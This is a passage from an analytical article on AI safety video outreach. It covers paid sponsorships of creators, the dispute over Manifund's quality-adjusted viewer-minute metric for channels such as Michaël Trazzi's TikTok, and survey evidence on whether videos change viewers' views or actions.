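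Green told the newspaper that he wants viewers to hear a variety of views, and that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Sponsors don't necessarily need a creator who shares their fears, but viewers may take a trusted presenter's video as a sign of what the presenter believes.

*Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (fromjason.xyz, 2025) attacks the SciShow episode. It argues that the whole video is an advertisement for ControlAI, whereas an ordinary sponsor gets a slot in the middle. It doesn't claim that the link was hidden. Green recommends the group at the end, and the video's description sends viewers to its campaign tools. The essay also points out that Green read out a well-known one-sentence statement on AI risk almost word for word but left out "extinction", the danger it names, a simplification that made the message milder. The essay says that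 this isn't the statement signed by multiple Nobel laureates, but Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both won Nobel Prizes in 2024, signed it.

In a video posted on September 5, 2026, the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said that a lobbying organization had offered her a large fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. According to Huxiu, the organization wouldn't name its funder and had already written a script that specified which papers she should cite and the fear she should show. She refused, and said that people were also paying for optimistic messages about AI and that creators don't disclose most such deals. Because the funder is unnamed, it is unclear whether the offer came from an established AI safety group.

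The best-known group paying for pro-AI messages is Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to a political fundraising group backed by major technology industry figures. WIRED reported that the campaign paid influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Huxiu, also citing WIRED, says the offers were $5,000 per TikTok video.

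Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, later found a wider network on X. It traced posts whose shortened links passed through the same tracking address, which it connected to the marketing firm Urban Legend. It concluded that more than 80 influencers had likely been paid to promote articles, most of which favored the AI industry and some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention payment. One was labeled an ad and named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment. The evidence for payment is mostly circumstantial, and the posts promoted articles instead of videos, but the same influencers could just as easily post clips.

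Viewers could therefore discover the documented safety sponsorships more easily than those behind most of the pro-industry posts on X, though Hossenfelder's account is a reason not to assume this holds for every deal. Disclosure also doesn't make a script accurate. A viewer who knows that ControlAI paid for a video still has to judge whether it describes an experiment fairly.

### Asking experts to check scripts

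Some creators have tried to fix errors before they post. In 2025 Caitlin, who had a six-month grant to move into AI policy, shared her first two TikTok and Instagram episodes on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers work on AI safety. Until then, friends and roommates had reviewed her work. She asked for feedback on her style and on how she broke down complex ideas into one- to two-minute videos. One commenter suggested fifteen alternatives to "skeptical optimism", her description of the tone she wanted, but didn't comment on the content of the videos.

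She also warned that the videos would be fairly unpolished, because she planned to post as many as she could and learn from the results. Expert review is hard to fit into that schedule, and harder still for Trazzi, who tries to post clips soon after an interview appears. A reviewer also can't rewrite what Harris or Hinton said. The most useful check on a clip would be to watch the few minutes before and after it in the original interview and see whether the cut or the caption has changed the meaning.

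## What a short view is worth: cost, attention and action

An accurate clip does little good if people barely watch it. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch, who directs some of Manifund's grants, and Austin Chen tried to measure how much worthwhile attention AI safety channels get for their money. They counted viewer-minutes (one person watching one minute of video), adjusted them for quality, and divided the resulting quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVMs) by cost.

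### The formula

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give plain viewer-minutes. Abramovitch collected views and lengths with a script, and assumed that people watched 33% of each video unless the creator sent him better data. The other three terms are his judgments:

- Audience is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population. Most channels should score between 1 and 10, but an audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
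- Fidelity is how well an important message reaches the viewer, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a YouTuber who explains AI safety research. Someone who would trade four minutes of a video for one minute of Miles should give that video 0.25.
- Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants people to hear.

Costs included the market value of creators' unpaid time, minus any revenue from ads and sponsors.

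The best results came from two channels that earned money and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes, "not from long podcasts or short-form videos". One of those channels, The Cognitive Revolution, is a podcast, but its revenue had covered two-thirds of its estimated cost. Good channels produced 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, while a Super Bowl ad would buy about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, or 24 QAVM after adjusting for its mostly American audience.

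Only one of the ten channels, Michaël Trazzi's TikTok, was short-form. Abramovitch later called his conclusion about length a very weak claim because the sample was so small.

### Why one figure was 18 and the other 389

Trazzi replied the next day, in a comment under Abramovitch and Austin's post, that his TikTok should have been listed at 389 QAVM per dollar, not 18. He cut the cost from $24,000 to $8,000, for the four weeks he had worked on the Manifund grant, which tripled the result. The remaining factor of about seven came from raising their estimate of viewer-minutes, which he said was far too low.

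Trazzi called both figures QAVM, but they appear to be plain viewer-minutes per dollar. The original quality score for his TikTok was 0.1, so 389 QAVM per dollar on an $8,000 budget would have required 31 million viewer-minutes. He later reported a total of 4.15 million from June 15 to September 10, and treated the figure of 18 as unadjusted.

| Version | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
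|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 432,000 | $24,000 | 18 |
| Trazzi's first correction | 3.1 million | $8,000 | 389 |
| June 15 to September 10, including unpaid weeks | 4.15 million | $26,000 | 160 |

(The first two totals for viewer-minutes are worked back from the other columns.)

Abramovitch had the better argument about cost. He counted unpaid time for every creator, because otherwise a channel would look efficient for as long as its owner went without a salary. Trazzi had been posting for about 13 weeks, which comes to $26,000 at $2,000 a week, and he told Abramovitch he could use that figure. Trazzi had the better argument about minutes watched, since he added up the watch time TikTok reported to him, while Abramovitch multiplied views by an average video length and a guess at the share watched. The ranking's data imply about 5.2 million views, so Abramovitch's original estimate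 works out to about 5 seconds per view and Trazzi's to about 48.

The figure of 160 viewer-minutes per dollar is the most defensible of the three because its minutes and costs cover the same weeks. It is somewhat better than the 120 that Mox, a San Francisco community space, cited for AI safety video in general when it announced a fellowship for creators.

Like Trazzi, Miles disputed the ranking. He wrote that it had overstated his funding by a factor of 3.3 and left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile. By his count, it had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Correcting only the TikTok entry would therefore give a misleading picture of how short-form video compares.

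### The argument over quality

Once the minutes and costs are corrected, the TikTok's ranking depends almost entirely on the three judgments. Trazzi gave his own scores a few days after the post appeared.

| | Abramovitch and Austin | Trazzi |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 2 | 3 |
| Fidelity | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Alignment | about 0.5 (implied by the total) | 0.75 |
| Combined score | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| QAVM per dollar, at 160 viewer-minutes | 16 | about 160 |

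The clips are less cost-effective than a Super Bowl ad under the first set of scores, but as cost-effective as the good YouTube channels under the second.

The worth of a view depends most on how faithfully the clip conveys the message. Abramovitch thought clips of other people's podcasts don't convey a message very well. Trazzi answered that a clip usually carries the message in the speaker's own words, and that most of his viewer-minutes came from fairly long clips. Six of his ten most-watched clips ran for more than a minute, and four of those ran for more than two. He said clips of 10 to 20 seconds rarely got many views.

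Trazzi first scored the fidelity of his clips at 0.9. Neel Nanda, who had donated to the grant, found it hard to imagine that score being reasonable for anything on TikTok. He pictured people scrolling idly, watching part of a clip and moving on, and thought that even those who became interested would miss large chunks before they started paying attention. Trazzi agreed and halved the score, but his reason was that Abramovitch had given The Cognitive Revolution 0.5 and he didn't want to rate a TikTok above that. This made his score consistent with Abramovitch's but didn't address Nanda's point about distraction. Fidelity is supposed to measure what viewers take in, and Trazzi had rated the content of his clips instead.

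The audience scores are shaky too. Abramovitch gave Miles a 12 after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. Trazzi pointed out that Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber, so people already in the field were bound to name him. Multiplying all three scores made a minute of Miles worth 120 minutes of Trazzi's TikTok. That ratio may make sense for recruiting researchers, but it is much harder to defend if the aim is to inform voters.

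### Whether minutes are the right unit

Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, thought the result against short-form video came directly from the choice of metric. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long, in-depth video, because people say the most important things first. Under the formula, the long video scores higher, with 240 million viewer-minutes against 200 million.

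Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but he was fairly confident he would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. The two men's preferences are compatible. Kaufman's implies that an hour-long view is worth less than 25 two-minute views, and Abramovitch's implies that it is worth more than about 17 to 20.

Michael Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute matters far less to a viewer than the first, and suggested measuring value by the logarithm of minutes watched. An hour would then be worth only about six two-minute viewings, so short-form video would compare much better with longer video.

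He also ranked the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok came first with 217, followed by AI in Context, a channel run by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, with 36. Miles had 7. This ranking has the opposite fault to the original, since someone who swipes away after a second counts as much as someone who watches for half an hour. Dickens then combined the two measures with a geometric mean, which put AI in Context first and the TikTok fifth. But he used the old figure of 18 viewer-minutes per dollar for the TikTok. With 160, the TikTok also comes first on the combined measure.

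Abramovitch defended minutes as a rough proxy for engagement. He asked when anyone had ever acted because of a video of a minute or less, compared with a ten-minute video, a podcast or a book. He added that short-form viewers scroll very passively for hours.

Advertising rates give his view some support. Drew Spartz wrote that long YouTube videos earn roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views from YouTube's ads and usually five to ten times as much from sponsors. Short-form views, he wrote, earn 10 to 100 times less from both. He had decided against making short videos because he thought their creators had so little influence over their audiences that they couldn't really get viewers to buy products, let alone join a protest.

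Part of that gap reflects time. Someone who watches a third of a ten-minute video spends 200 seconds on it, about four times the 48 seconds that Trazzi's figures imply for one of his clips. If Spartz's rates apply to those clips, a minute spent on the longer video would still be worth 2 to 25 times as much to advertisers as a minute spent on a clip. Spartz's own income also fits Kaufman's argument. His 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views and his 10-minute video about $4, so four times the length earned less than twice as much per view. Spartz attributed the difference to how many ads YouTube shows. Advertisers pay for sales, though, and a view that sells nothing might still introduce someone to AI risk.

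### Paying a full salary for clips

Impact per dollar also depends on what the work should cost, which donors had argued about on Manifund a month earlier. Abramovitch doubted that the work deserved a six-figure annual rate. Another commenter worked out that each clip would cost $100 to $300 and called this "weirdly expensive". Abramovitch was fairly confident that he could get four or five times the impact by paying students or people in poorer countries.

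Trazzi replied that a cheaper recruit would have to build an audience from nothing, with a high chance of failure, and that few people understand both video editing and AI safety. He said nonprofits already paid him this rate and that he charged companies at least 30% more. Spartz supported him, ranking him among the five most knowledgeable of the hundred or so people Spartz had talked to who were interested in this kind of work. Trazzi also compared his price with that of TikTok ads, which he put at $5 to $15 per thousand views. His clips soon cost less than $2 per thousand.

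Abramovitch objected to the price as much as the format, and nobody seems to have tested his alternative. If he was right, short clips are a much better investment than the figure of 160 suggests, but not at Trazzi's rate.

### What viewers do next

One commenter compared QAVMs to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. People who fund these videos want viewers to do something eventually, such as change careers, donate or write to a politician.

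The most detailed figures for a single clip are for Trazzi's most viewed TikTok, a clip of Eric Schmidt that had 1.4 million views by mid-September. He reported that 15.5% of viewers, or 217,000, watched all of it, and that 11,000 people followed him. The new followers equal 0.8% of views, or 5% of the viewers who finished, if every new follower watched to the end. But he also wrote that retention was 18% at the halfway point and 10% at the end, which would mean about 140,000 people finished, and he didn't explain the difference. On either figure, more than 80% of viewers left before the end.

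In the month before the grant, about 0.5% of viewers, some 5,000 people, clicked on his profile, and his three pinned videos got 4,000 views from those visits. His profile had no clickable link at the time, so nobody could count how many would have gone on to a site about AI safety. He also kept calls to action out of the clips to protect their reach, so his own choices partly explain the lack of measured action.

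A video that did ask for action got a strong response. In May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations posted *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, about how quickly people can email their representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. Trazzi (2025) reported in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that it led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. He credited the creator's persistence, since asking for emails was the video's whole point. Based on conversations with the people involved, he believed that a collaboration between ControlAI and the channel Rational Animations had produced far fewer emails from 1.4 million views. If so, its rate was below 0.15%.

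This is good evidence that a direct request matters more than the size of the audience. It is weak evidence about short-form video, because the 17 seconds are the time it takes to send the email, and Trazzi doesn't give the length of the video. Someone who swipes past a clip may also be less willing to stop and open a form than someone who chose to watch. The total is a count of emails, so one viewer could have sent several.

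Trazzi then proposed replacing minutes in the formula with views multiplied by successful calls to action per view. His own clips would score zero because they had no calls to action. He acknowledged that this measure could be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. He also suggested adding a factor for how neglected a kind of video is, which would probably raise the scores of TikTok clips, and one for originality, which would lower them.

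Matt Brooks thought that almost nobody acts on any video, even a good 30-minute one, and that a short video is valuable mainly because it changes what the feed shows next. He would rather have 20 million views of 25 seconds than 500,000 podcast views of 30 minutes, even though the podcast would have more total viewing time, because many podcast listeners are already convinced. His argument is similar to Trazzi's case for progressive exposure, and is equally hard to check with public data.

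80,000 Hours has also struggled to put a value on time spent watching its long-form videos. Its first two big videos for AI in Context cost 11 and 39 cents per hour watched, including staff time. Trazzi's 160 viewer-minutes per dollar is about 38 cents an hour, almost the same as the second. But 80,000 Hours could only guess how an hour of video compares with an hour spent reading its website, and its guesses ranged from a third as valuable to a three-hundredth. At the lowest value, enough viewing to match an hour of reading costs $33 for the first video and $117 for the second. The team had no good data on whether the videos changed anyone's behavior.

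### Surveys and experiments

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about threats to humanity's survival, has tried to measure changes of mind directly. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes its first study, in which 500 American and Dutch participants each read an article or watched a video about AI. Before and after, they listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. On average, 40% moved AI up their list or added it. The average probability they gave to extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles.

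The study had no control group, and people who have just watched a video about AI can easily guess which answer the researchers are interested in. It also didn't follow participants over time, but cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. Otto later reported an average lasting conversion rate of 22% across the group's work.

Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, a follow-up with 350 Americans in April 2023, found a small positive relationship between a video's length and its effect, but tested too few videos to be sure. It left social media posts to future research. Before seeing anything, 12% of these participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 7% four months earlier. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports much higher awareness, so a video today may convert a smaller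 share of its viewers because more of them already know about the danger.

The 22% rate can't be applied to TikTok views. Participants had signed up for a survey and were supposed to watch the whole video, while most people who saw the Schmidt clip left before halfway. Applying the rate only to those who finished gives about 31,000 to 48,000 people, or 2 to 3% of views. Even this estimate is probably too high, because the Schmidt clip covered AI progress in general and wasn't made to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction.

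As of December 2026, there appears to be no published randomized experiment on short-form videos about AI risk. Three other studies come closest. A pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach* found that brief explainers raised concern about AI and support for regulation among 100 participants. CFG and its partners tested messages about AI on 1,063 people in 2025. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with long and short texts about international relations. The researchers expected the video to produce the strongest emotional responses, but it didn't.

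A trial that measured only opinions would not show whether people act on what they watch. In recent persuasion experiments, AI chatbots got more people to sign petitions, but there was no sign that the messages that changed attitudes most also changed behavior most.
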